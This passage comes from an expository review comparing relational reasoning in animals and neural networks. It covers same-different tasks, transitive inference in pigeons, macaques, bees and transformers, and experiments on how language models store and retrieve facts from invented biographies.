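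Tong and Pehlevan first built a four-unit solution by hand. Two units have the same weights for both items and a readout of 1. The other two have opposite weights for the two items and a readout of −ρ, where ρ is a positive number to be chosen later. The table shows the results, without the fraction, when z = (1, 2) is paired with itself and then with (−1, 1).

| Weights on first item | Weights on second item | Readout | Unit's output for (1, 2) and (1, 2) | Unit's output for (1, 2) and (−1, 1) |
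|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −ρ | 0 | 3 |
| −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −ρ | 0 | 0 |
| **f, leaving out the fraction** | | | **6** | **3 − 3ρ** |

For the identical pair, the opposite weights cancel, so f is 6 whatever ρ is. For the different pair, f is 3 − 3ρ. If ρ is 1, f is zero and the network gives no answer. If ρ is 2, f is −3 and the network correctly answers "different". The negative readouts therefore have to be larger in magnitude than the positive ones, and increasing their magnitude doesn't harm the answer for identical pairs.

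With random symbols, the network identifies different pairs correctly with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50 percent when ρ is 1, about 70 percent when it is 2 and about 94 percent when it is 10. Errors remain because these four units compare only the sums of the two lists, so they would classify (1, 2) and (2, 1) as the same. A larger network can weight the numbers in many different ways, so such coincidences matter much less.

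Training can produce this kind of solution. Tong and Pehlevan proved that, for a simplified network with unlimited data, the weights that best separate "same" pairs from "different" pairs are equal for units that favor "same" and opposite for units that favor "different". The same pattern appeared in simulations of the original network, and the negative readouts generally grew larger.

### Rich and lazy learning

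Whether the pattern appears depends on γ, which controls how much the hidden units change in training. In "rich" learning, with γ near 1, their weights change a lot to fit the task. In "lazy" learning, with γ near zero, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network can use only the features that its random units happen to detect.

A rich network needs to train on only a few symbols to generalize to new ones. Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula predicts 75 percent accuracy on new symbols after training on two, about 91 percent after three and about 97 percent after five. Their simulations closely matched these predictions. The length of the lists makes no difference.

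A lazy network can also learn the task, because same and different pairs have different statistics. For example, the sum of all the numbers in a pair has twice the variance when the second list repeats the first. But learning from such clues takes many examples. Tong and Pehlevan proved an upper limit on the error of a very wide lazy network, and keeping that limit low requires the number of training symbols to grow with the square of *d*. Doubling the length of the lists could therefore require four times as many symbols. This is a worst case, but in simulations lazy networks did need many more symbols and got worse as the lists grew longer.

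The same kind of network gave mostly the same results on images. Richer networks needed fewer examples to learn to compare patterns of black and white squares, or shapes made of five squares that could appear rotated. The exception was deciding whether two photographs showed the same class of object. Richer learning helped up to a point on this task, but the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted the training photographs.

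Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks, which need extensive training and remain sensitive to irrelevant details, while humans and language-trained apes may resemble rich ones. They present this as speculation, and nobody has a direct way to measure richness in a living brain.

### Templates and symbols a transformer has never seen

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied a broader set of problems that they call template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders. Same-different has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. Training might include AA, BB and AB, and the test might use CC and CD. In another task, short programs assign different values to two variables and print one of them. The test changes the variable names.

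They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer can learn any task of this kind, provided that no string fits two templates and the training data are large and varied enough. Their limit on the error has one part that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another that shrinks as the symbols become more diverse. They measure diversity by how often the most common symbol appears, so if one symbol appears in half of the examples, adding hundreds of rare ones barely helps.

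In the same-different task with equally common symbols, the diversity measure is half the number of symbols. Going from 8 to 128 symbols raises it from 4 to 64, which cuts the second part of the limit to a quarter of its value. Pigeons and monkeys similarly improved with more pictures, although a mathematical limit for transformers can't be used to predict an animal's score.

The proof works because attention compares tokens. A table of which positions in a string hold the same symbol is identical for AA and CC, so a transformer that uses it doesn't need to have seen C. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and everything else stays at its random starting values. Transfer therefore doesn't require rich learning, since a suitable architecture can make the relation available before training starts.

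Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that fully connected networks, the kind Tong and Pehlevan used, fail on unseen symbols however much data they are trained on. The two results are compatible because the symbols are encoded differently. In the proof, each symbol has its own input, so training teaches the network nothing about a new symbol's input. Tong and Pehlevan represented every symbol as a pattern across the same *d* inputs, so what the network learned about those inputs also applied to new symbols.

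Judging a new symbol is also easier than producing it. Transformers with large embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) fail to copy a symbol that never appeared in training, even when copying is the whole task. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes this. A different one-number addition, which makes tokens easier to compare, reduced the data needed for template tasks by about a factor of ten.

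### Same-different with images

In early experiments, convolutional networks trained from scratch on pairs of shapes tended to memorize the training images. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) confirmed this with random closed squiggles in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. After training on 6,400 images made from 1,200 shapes, both a convolutional network and a vision transformer performed at chance on new squiggles.

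The results changed when training started from models that had already learned from images and captions by a method called CLIP. The table gives the accuracy of the CLIP transformer after further training on one type of object. Each score is the median of five runs, and every test used objects absent from the further training.

| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Colored shapes | Photographed objects |
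|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Colored shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The model trained on squiggles had to compare outlines, which also worked on the other images. The models trained on colored shapes or photographs could rely on color and texture, which don't help with squiggles. So a model could score perfectly on new photographs without having learned sameness in general. Even the squiggle result was not completely reliable, because one of the five runs transferred much less well.

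These pretrained models do not count as controlled rearing, because nobody knows how many of the web images used to train CLIP show matching objects or have captions that mention them. Probes of the CLIP transformer's internal activity scored between 80 and 100 percent before any further training, so the model already contained much of the necessary information. The experiment shows that a standard transformer can represent the relation in a form that applies widely, but it does not show what experience is enough to teach it.

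In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks from scratch on ten types of shape, using two training methods on identical data. With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy mostly stayed near 50 percent, even on new examples of the types they had trained on.

The other method was meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn quickly. The network adjusts its weights using four to ten labeled images of one type of shape, then is tested on three more. Training changes the starting weights to improve performance on those three, which favors solutions that work beyond the first few images. The deepest network, with six convolutional layers, became almost perfect on new examples. The researchers then left one type of shape at a time out of training and tested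 the network on it. Accuracy was about 95 percent or higher for all but three types.

Since the data were the same, the training method must have made the difference. But the test seems to have been easier than it sounds, because each test episode, like those in training, included a few labeled examples of the new shapes, which an animal seeing new pictures for the first time does not get. Ordinary training from scratch can also succeed, as it did for Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks on simpler images, whose patterns always lined up with a grid.

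### Do training items and learning regime explain the animal results?

The number of training items explains part of the disagreement. Researchers who trained pigeons on a handful of pictures and saw no transfer could easily conclude that pigeons lacked the concept, when a larger set would have revealed it. But it can't explain why the ducklings succeeded after seeing only one pair, why the capuchins failed with 288, or why Wright's pigeons succeeded with three items once they had to peck the sample 20 times. The tasks also differed in what they required. A duckling only had to follow what seemed familiar, while a pigeon in a same-different task had to learn a separate response for each relation.

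The case for learning regime is weaker, because nobody has tested it in animals. The theory predicts that irrelevant detail should greatly increase the number of items a lazy learner needs but have little effect on a rich one. Researchers could test this by training pigeons and monkeys on sets of 16, 64 and 256 pictures, either plain or full of irrelevant detail, after checking that both species can tell the pictures apart. If the detail increased the number of pictures pigeons need much more than the number monkeys need, that would support Tong and Pehlevan's suggestion. An equal increase would mean that some other difference explains the gap. Recordings of brain activity before and after training could show whether neurons had come to respond to sameness itself.

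Wright and Kelly propose giving the same-different task to adult ducks that had imprinted on matching or mixed pairs, and comparing them with ducks that had imprinted on single objects or on their mothers. If the ducks that imprinted on pairs had learned a relation they could use for other purposes, they should learn the task faster than the others. They might instead be biased toward the one relation they knew, or show no benefit.

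Neither experiment would separate sameness from variety, but a modified duckling test could. Ducklings imprinted on two identical plain objects would choose between two pairs of cubes. One pair would share the same many-colored pattern, and the other would be plain cubes of different colors. The patterned cubes match but have more variety. A duckling that had learned sameness should follow the patterned pair, and one that had learned to prefer low variety should follow the plain pair.

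## Transitive inference in animals and trained networks

Judging sameness takes only one pair of items, but transitive inference requires combining information from several. For example, someone who hears that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol can infer that Alice is taller than Carol without seeing them side by side. Many animals pass tests of this ability, and so do small networks trained from scratch. Psychologists disagree about whether the animals have learned an order or only how rewarding each item tends to be.

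### The five-item test

In the standard experiment, an animal chooses between two of five items, such as colored lights. The researchers label the items A to E and train the animal on four pairs: A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E. Choosing the item with the earlier letter earns food. The animal never sees the letters, so only the food indicates an order. Once it chooses well, the researchers give it pairs it has never seen.

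Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, explains why three items are too few to test transitive inference. With A, B and C, the only new pair is A and C. Choosing A has always earned food and choosing C never has, so the animal can get the answer right without relating either item to B. With five items, researchers can test B against D. Each of these earned food in one training pair and not in the other, and the animal has never seen them together. If the animal remembers only how often each item was the right choice, it should have no preference.

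Bryant and Trabasso used this design in 1971 and found that four-year-old children could succeed. McGonigle and Chalmers adapted it for squirrel monkeys in 1977, and researchers have since reported success in at least 20 species.

Two patterns are common. In the symbolic distance effect, accuracy rises as the items get farther apart in the order, so B against E is easier than B against D. In the end-item effect, pairs that include the first or last item are easier than others. The distance effect fits better with the idea that animals represent the items in order, like numbers on a line, than with the idea that they reason from one pair to the next. Reasoning pair by pair would take more steps for B against E and leave more room for error.

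### Explaining the choice by reward

According to value transfer theory, an item gains some of the value of the better item it appears with. B should therefore gain more than D, because B appears with A, which is always rewarded, while D appears with C, which is rewarded only some of the time. Zentall describes an experiment in which pigeons preferred an item that had appeared with a reliably rewarded partner to one that had appeared with an unreliably rewarded partner, although they had never received food for choosing either item, so value can transfer. But when other researchers made A about as rewarding as C, pigeons still preferred B to D, so value transfer can't be the whole explanation.

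Other reward-based models raise an item's value when choosing it earns food and lower it when it doesn't. These models can produce a preference for B because animals don't choose the items equally often. A pigeon soon learns that A is always rewarded, so it rarely picks B from that pair and rarely finds B unrewarded. C is rewarded less reliably, so the pigeon keeps picking D over C by mistake. B can therefore end up with a better record than D even though the training schedule is the same for both.

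Zentall concludes that models of this kind fit most of the published data if researchers choose suitable settings. The freedom to choose those settings makes the fit less impressive. Exceptions include some of the adult hens in *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* (2024), whose choices an associative model alone could not explain.

### Over-rewarding one item

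Reward models predict that if a pigeon gets hundreds of extra trials with D and E, D should become more attractive than B because it has earned so much food. Lazareva and Wasserman ran this experiment, which Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) describe in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. The pigeons still chose B over D as consistently as birds without the extra training. In simulations, the reward models either fell to chance or initially favored D.

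Jensen and colleagues adapted the experiment for three macaques and 33 students, using seven items, A to G. Each macaque session used new images and began with 40 trials of F against G. The macaques then saw every neighboring pair and every pair containing F or G, and finally all 21 pairs. So when F first appeared with one of the other five images, choosing F had always earned a reward.

The students chose F on about 80 percent of their first trials of this kind, but had reversed the preference by the fourth. The macaques chose F less than half the time on the first trial. This can't have been transitive inference, because they had no information about the new images. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the macaques had learned from earlier sessions (there were 130 in all) that images from the opening block belong near the bottom of the list. A preference for new images would have the same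 effect. They doubt this second explanation because the macaques were slow to learn pairs such as B and C, but a preference for new images couldn't have helped there, since both images were new.

The macaques and students also got feedback on every pair containing F, which makes those pairs a poor test of inference. The last phase, when B first appeared with D, was a better test. By then each had been the right choice against three items and the wrong one against one: B was right against C, F and G and wrong against A, and D was right against E, F and G and wrong against C. Both species succeeded on the new pairs among A to E, and the extra reward for F did no apparent harm. The macaques showed a clear distance effect, while the students showed one mainly in their response times.

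But reward history does affect choices. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave ten pigeons extra training on C and D. Accuracy on that pair rose from 40 to 79 percent, while accuracy on the B and C pair fell from 87 to 47 percent. The pigeons preferred B to D before and after the extra training.

A single value for each item can explain all of this. At first B was worth more than C, and C about the same as D. The extra food then raised C to the level of B, but B was still worth more than D. Extra trials with C and D can't make D more attractive, so this is an easier test for a reward account than Lazareva and Wasserman's. Also, B was green and D yellow for every bird, so a color preference may have contributed.

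### Why honeybees are indifferent

Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, tested 211 honeybees while fully controlling their rewards. They harnessed the bees in small tubes and presented one odor at a time. A bee extends its tongue-like proboscis when it expects sugar. The researchers presented the higher odor of each pair just before the sugar and the lower odor after it, so only the higher odor signaled that sugar was coming. Since the bees made no choices, their choices could not give B a better record than D.

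In all five groups, the bees responded about equally to B and D. They responded most to the odor that had always preceded sugar and least to the one that never had. When the last pair in training included C, their response to C shifted toward what they had just learned about it. These results fit a learner that keeps a record of rewards, weighted toward recent ones.

But the experiment gave the bees little reason to learn an order, because they never had to compare two odors. A "pair" was two odors that the researchers trained in the same phase. Giurfa and colleagues also count the result against value transfer, but that theory is about items that appear together. An earlier experiment avoided both problems by having free-flying bees choose between two patterns in a maze. Those bees also showed no preference between B and D, even though B had the better ratio of rewarded to unrewarded choices.

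Paper wasps did prefer B to D in a 2019 experiment that used electric shocks, but the researchers did not measure how much time the wasps spent with each color, so the wasps' experience of B and D may have differed. Giurfa and colleagues suggest that honeybees are limited by memory. A foraging bee stays with one kind of flower while those flowers remain productive, and rarely needs to keep several rewards in mind at once.

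### How a network can succeed with one number per item

Suppose a network gives each item a rank, r, and scores a pair by subtraction:

score(X, Y) = r(X) − r(Y)

The model scores a pair of items, X and Y, by subtracting Y's rank from X's. It chooses X if the score is positive and Y if it is negative. Training requires a score of at least 1 for A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Many sets of ranks meet this requirement, including 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. But training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the ranks are the weights, the penalty favors the set with the smallest sum of squares.

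For any five numbers with mean m,

sum of squares = 5m² + (1/5) × (sum of the squared differences between all ten pairs)

The first term is smallest when the mean is zero. The second depends on the differences between items. Each step down the order must be at least 1, so items k places apart must differ by at least k, and all the differences are smallest when every step is exactly 1. The ranks are therefore 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. Their squares add up to 10, compared with 30 for the ranks 4 to 0. B beats D by 1 − (−1) = 2, although every margin in training was only 1. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) proves the same result for an order of any length.

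Any ranks that put B ahead of C by 1 and C ahead of D by 1 must put B ahead of D by 2, with or without the penalty. The penalty matters when a network can also memorize, because the network could then store a separate answer for each trained pair and leave all the ranks at zero, and B against D would score zero.

Networks usually do some of both. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) describes the mixture with a number, α, for networks that represent pairs in a fixed way and train only the final layer. α ranges from 0 for a compositional representation, which represents the two items separately, to 1 for a conjunctive one, which represents each pair as a unit with nothing in common with other pairs. A standard network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. With that α and five items, the paper's formula gives ranks of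 about 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08. The table compares the scores on some untrained pairs.

| Untrained pair | Places apart | Score when α = 0 | Score when α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 1.08 |
| A over D | 3 | 3 | 1.54 |
| A over E | 4 | 4 | 2.16 |

If a higher score means fewer errors, both columns show a distance effect. Only the second shows an end-item effect, because there A beats C by more than B beats D. So a network that combines ranks with a little memorization reproduces both patterns found in animals. It also scores exactly 1 on the trained pairs, slightly more than on B against D. The students in Jensen and colleagues' experiment also did slightly better on neighboring pairs than on pairs two places apart.

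Singh looked for a representation of rank in a one-layer transformer trained only on neighboring pairs from orders of 10, 15 or 20 items. Singh analyzed the network at the point in training when it was most accurate on new pairs. At that point, its representations of the items lay close to a line in the correct order, and its confidence grew with the distance between items. No such line formed without weight decay. With further training, both the line and the accuracy on new pairs deteriorated. The results therefore show that a transformer can learn this solution, but not that continued training will preserve it.

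In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024), networks learned different solutions to the task, and some had to hold items in working memory. People's behavior was inconsistent with one of the more intuitive types of solution.

### Is a rank a value or a place in an order?

A rank and a reward value are both single numbers that a learner adjusts through feedback, but they respond differently to extra training. In a typical reward model, the value of D predicts the reward for choosing D, so every success against E pushes that value closer to its maximum. In a network trained to reach a fixed margin, extra trials change nothing once D is ahead of E by that margin. A fixed margin would explain why Lazareva and Wasserman's pigeons continued to prefer B.

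It would also explain the students' early mistake. When a network is trained on F and G alone, the smallest ranks are 0.5 for F and −0.5 for G, with unseen items at zero. The network would at first prefer F to a new image and a new image to G, as the students did.

Even so, a rank that affects only one kind of choice is a very limited representation of an order. Using the same order for a different purpose would be better evidence. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which animals applied what they had learned to a different serial task, and others in which changing the size of an item's reward did not disrupt their inferences. A reward value would not readily explain either result.

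Assigning each item a number also doesn't work for every transitive relation. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied networks whose internal representations stay fixed, as in the lazy learning discussed earlier. Such a network can score a new pair of familiar items only by adding a number for the first item to a number for the second. These sums are enough to order items, but not to tell whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. The network should give positive scores to A with C and D with F, and negative scores to A with F and D with C. But the two same-group scores have the same total as the two mixed scores, because both totals add the same four numbers. The network therefore can't get all four pairs right, even though the task only requires inferring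 from A = B and B = C that A = C.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the context

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers from scratch to order seven images of handwritten characters. In the in-weights version, the order never changed, and the training questions were only about neighboring images. The transformer then answered questions about the other pairs, showing a distance effect and an end-item effect.

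In the in-context version, the order changed with every sequence. Each sequence listed all the neighboring pairs with their answers, then ended with one of them as the query. The transformer learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. On pairs that were not in the list, it performed at chance unless one of the items came from an end of the order. Pairs with an end item require no inference, because that item either always wins or always loses. Ten runs with different random seeds gave the same result.

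Despite this failure, transformers can learn to make transitive inferences from context. In training, the transformer could always copy the answer from the context, so nothing favored learning an order over copying, just as nothing in the "dax wug" lines favored reversal over word-by-word habits. When Geerts and colleagues added questions about non-neighboring pairs to the training, the transformer learned to infer the answers for such pairs in new orders, although it showed no distance effect.

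They also trained a transformer on linear regression, a task with no ordered lists. Each sequence contained pairs of x and y values related by a hidden linear rule that changed between sequences. Without further training, this transformer passed the transitive test and showed both effects. To predict a new y value, it had to combine the examples instead of copying one, and a linear rule can also give each item in a list its own rank.

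In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers to work through many different orders by writing out intermediate steps, and then trained them on one fixed order of seven items. Accuracy rose with the distance between items on the fixed order, but fell with distance on new orders given in the context, because longer chains needed more steps. Forty people who did the same tasks showed the same reversal, and on the new orders they also took longer when the items were further apart.

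A small transformer learning in context may therefore copy, compare something like ranks, or follow a chain, depending on its earlier training. The direction of the distance effect helps distinguish the last two methods, which accuracy alone can't do.

### Tests on large language models

Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models on orders of 20 items, requiring a yes or no answer with no written reasoning. The models did better on orders that agreed with real-world knowledge, such as the relative sizes of animals, than on orders that contradicted it. But this result is weak evidence about inference, since a model could answer from memory without using the prompt.

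The researchers then asked the models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest model did better with the number line, especially when the order contradicted real-world knowledge. This fits the regression result, but it doesn't show that the models arranged the items in a line internally, because the circle may have been a confusing suggestion. The main text also refers to seven models, including Gemma 1B, while the appendix lists nine others, so it is unclear which models the researchers tested.

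Russin and colleagues compared stored knowledge and in-context learning more directly. To test stored knowledge, they asked language models about real-world scales, such as countries ordered by population. To test in-context learning, they listed neighboring pairs from a height ordering of people with arbitrary names. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between items on the real-world scales and fell with distance on the new orders. When the models reasoned in writing, they generally needed more text for the new orders, and more still as distance increased.

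The questions about new orders test transitive inference better, because the models couldn't have learned the invented heights in training. The questions about countries don't require transitive inference, since a model can compare two populations it has stored, or may have seen the comparison in its training text. The opposite distance effects still suggest the models handled the two kinds of question differently.

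The two methods can also conflict. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which one order was especially common, then gave them a context that reversed it. When the transformers answered immediately, they tended to follow the familiar order, so they scored below chance when the context determined the correct answers. With enough reasoning steps they followed the context, and pairs farther apart in the order needed more steps.

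Singh searched for ranks inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. One direction in the model's activity correlated with the order of the digits at about 0.81, but the correlation for the months was only 0.41. Singh attributes the weaker result to the months forming a cycle, but with only 12 months, a correlation of 0.41 could easily arise by chance.

### Orders with one exception

Real orders often have exceptions. A sports team may usually lose to stronger teams but regularly beat one of them. Cheng and Lippl studied such cases using nine items, A to I. Training included the eight neighboring pairs, with the earlier letter winning each time, and one exception in which F beats D. No ranking can fit all of these results, because D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D.

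The order outside the loop is still clear. C should beat G, for example, because a chain leads from C through D, E and F to G, and no chain leads back. Cheng and Lippl also checked this assumption against poker, where the chances of winning with different starting hands can form real loops. In most cases the items before the loop beat those after it.

A purely compositional network can't learn the loop. It gives D, E and F the same rank, which spreads the error evenly, and orders everything else correctly. A purely conjunctive network memorizes the loop but learns no ranks, so it can't order any pair it wasn't trained on. Networks between these extremes behave less predictably. The table shows the ranks Cheng and Lippl's formula gives when the network fits its training pairs as closely as it can.

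| Item | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| D | 0 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| G | −1 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| H | −2 | −0.55 | −0.09 |
| I | −3 | −1.15 | −0.36 |

At α = 0.15, the ranks inside the loop are reversed, with F above D, but C still beats G. At α = 0.5, G incorrectly beats C by a narrow margin. This happens because training favors ranks close to zero. The network could keep its ranks closest to zero by centering each of the two ordered groups, A to C and G to I, on zero, which would lower C and raise G. The ranks inside the loop would then be reversed, and the network would have to correct them with memorized answers. The ranks can move further in this direction when memorizing is easier.

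A stronger penalty on large weights makes the network get C against G wrong as well. The network also starts to get two training pairs wrong, D against E and E against F, while still getting the exception right, because the backward ranks support F over D but work against the correct answers on the other two pairs. Without an exception, a network of this kind never makes such systematic mistakes, unless it is purely conjunctive and can't generalize at all.

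Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions by fine-tuning four language models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5, on questions about which sports team or poker hand was likely to win. Some teams were invented to limit the influence of prior knowledge. The models generalized well on orders without an exception. On orders with an exception, they were mostly accurate within each ordered group, but their accuracy across the loop varied widely and sometimes fell below 50 percent.

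The models matched the theory most closely when the researchers retrained only the final layer and increased the penalty for changing it. The models then began to choose G over C, as predicted, while their accuracy within a group fell but never dropped below chance. Accuracy also fell faster on D against E and E against F than on the exception. The match is not very surprising, since this method closely resembles the mathematical model. The theory was less successful with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Changing the size of that set did not have the same effect as changing the penalty. But when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, lengthening the ordered groups did more harm than lengthening the loop, as the theory predicts.

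## Invented biographies and the retrieval of stored facts

In the transitive inference experiments, learners had to go beyond the pairs they had trained on. A seemingly much easier task is to answer a question using a fact that the training text stated outright, such as one in a biography. A correct answer from a model trained on the web doesn't show that it can do this, because its training data may have included the same question with its answer.

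In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of the models memorized the text almost perfectly but could not answer simple questions about it.

### The invented people

A program gave each person a unique name and picked a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. The sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, was always the location of the employer's headquarters. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. A model can't work out Forger's major from her birthplace or employer, so it must guess unless it has stored the major.

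The program then wrote a biography with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic dataset, each person had one biography, the attributes always came in the same order, and the name appeared only at the beginning.

After training a model on all the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" This taught the model the question format. They then asked the same six questions about the other half. The model had seen these people's biographies many times but had never seen a question about them.

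### Rewording and reordering

With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99 percent accuracy. But it answered 9.7 percent of the questions about the held-out people correctly. Birth dates raised this average over six attributes, because they always came straight after the name and the model got 33 percent of them right. Always answering "New York" would get 13.7 percent of the work cities right. If the model did no better than that on work cities, it averaged about 3 percent on the other four attributes.

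Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order:

| Biographies per person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

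Reordering helped more than rewording, but only when the same person's biography appeared in several orders. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings the same, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed after 1,350 passes through the basic biographies.

### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why variation helped, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and attached probes just before each attribute in a biography. In the basic dataset, the accuracy of a probe for the employer stayed at about 2 percent until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100 percent. So the model could produce the employer only after reading the earlier sentences.

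This method works in training because the earlier details identify a person almost as well as a name does. There are more than 13 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so very few of the 100,000 people share one. But a question contains only the name, which the model had not linked to the employer.

With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the model had reached any of them in the text. The name always comes first in these biographies, but the details that precede the employer vary. The model can therefore use the name to predict the employer in every version, but not the birth date, which sometimes comes after the employer.

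Another probe read the model's activity when the input was only a person's name. Across the datasets, its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Training these probes also slightly changed the model's input layer, so they did not measure an entirely unmodified model. But the agreement supports the idea that fine-tuning can teach a model to report an attribute only if training has already linked that attribute to the name.

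Only some of the people need several biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, then asked it about the original people, who still had one biography each. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrity biographies to store facts under people's names, and then done the same for anyone with a similar biography.

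### Adding the questions earlier

Allen-Zhu and Li found that one basic biography per person was also enough when they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6 percent accuracy.

The model first learned the answers to the training questions, and then the biographies of the people in those questions. It learned the other people's biographies and began to answer questions about them only later. The name is the only detail about the person in a question, so the model has to link the attribute to the name to answer it. Including questions from the beginning encourages this kind of storage while the model is still learning the biographies. Fine-tuning introduces them after the model has already stored the facts in another way.

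Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, and the mixture was unusual, with four question entries for every biography. Even so, the result shows that one biography per person contains enough information and that the architecture can learn to retrieve it. The 9.7 percent score came from combining uniform text with late questions.

### Using a fact without writing it down

In a second paper titled *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether a model could use a stored fact in a simple task. Their models had been trained on the reworded and reordered biographies and could report birth dates and majors almost perfectly. The new questions required the models to classify one person's attribute or compare two people's. For questions about majors, the researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99.

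The researchers trained one version of each model to answer directly. For another version, half of the training examples included a written hint, so that the model named the birth month or major before answering. The table shows accuracy on held-out people after training on questions about 50,000 others.

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
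| Which person's birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What remainder does the major's score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose major has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The direct answers about months show that a model can learn such a task, but very inefficiently. Although there are only 12 months to sort into odd and even, the model was right 76 percent of the time after 10,000 training examples. With majors, it barely improved on guessing. In a larger experiment, 2.5 million examples were not enough to teach a model to rank majors directly.

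Training with hints didn't help the model answer without one, and neither did extra practice at reporting single attributes. When the model has already written a hint such as "Communications; Music", it can read the majors from its context and only has to compare their scores. Retrieving part of a fact can also depend on what the model has already written. A model that gives a full birth date correctly may fail when asked for the year alone, because in training the year always followed the month and day.

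GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It correctly gave the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies 99 percent of the time. But when asked to say directly which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3 percent of the time.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

A model might also fail to retrieve facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. In a third *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) counted the information in the biographies in bits to measure how much a model can store. It takes one bit to pick out one of two equally likely options, two bits to pick out one of four, and log₂ n bits to pick out one of n.

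| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 28 days = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **47.59** |

The work city adds no information, because the employer determines it. Names add about 10.6 bits per person, or log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000) by the paper's formula, because the model must learn which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names are in use. This brings the total to about 58 bits per person.

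A model may have learned only some of this, or may be unsure of it. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore estimate the bits learned per parameter from the model's prediction errors:

R = (N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)) / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible sets of attributes and P the number of parameters. The model's average losses on names and attributes are p₁ and p₂. If the model predicts every attribute with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person's attributes contribute the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes contribute no bits.

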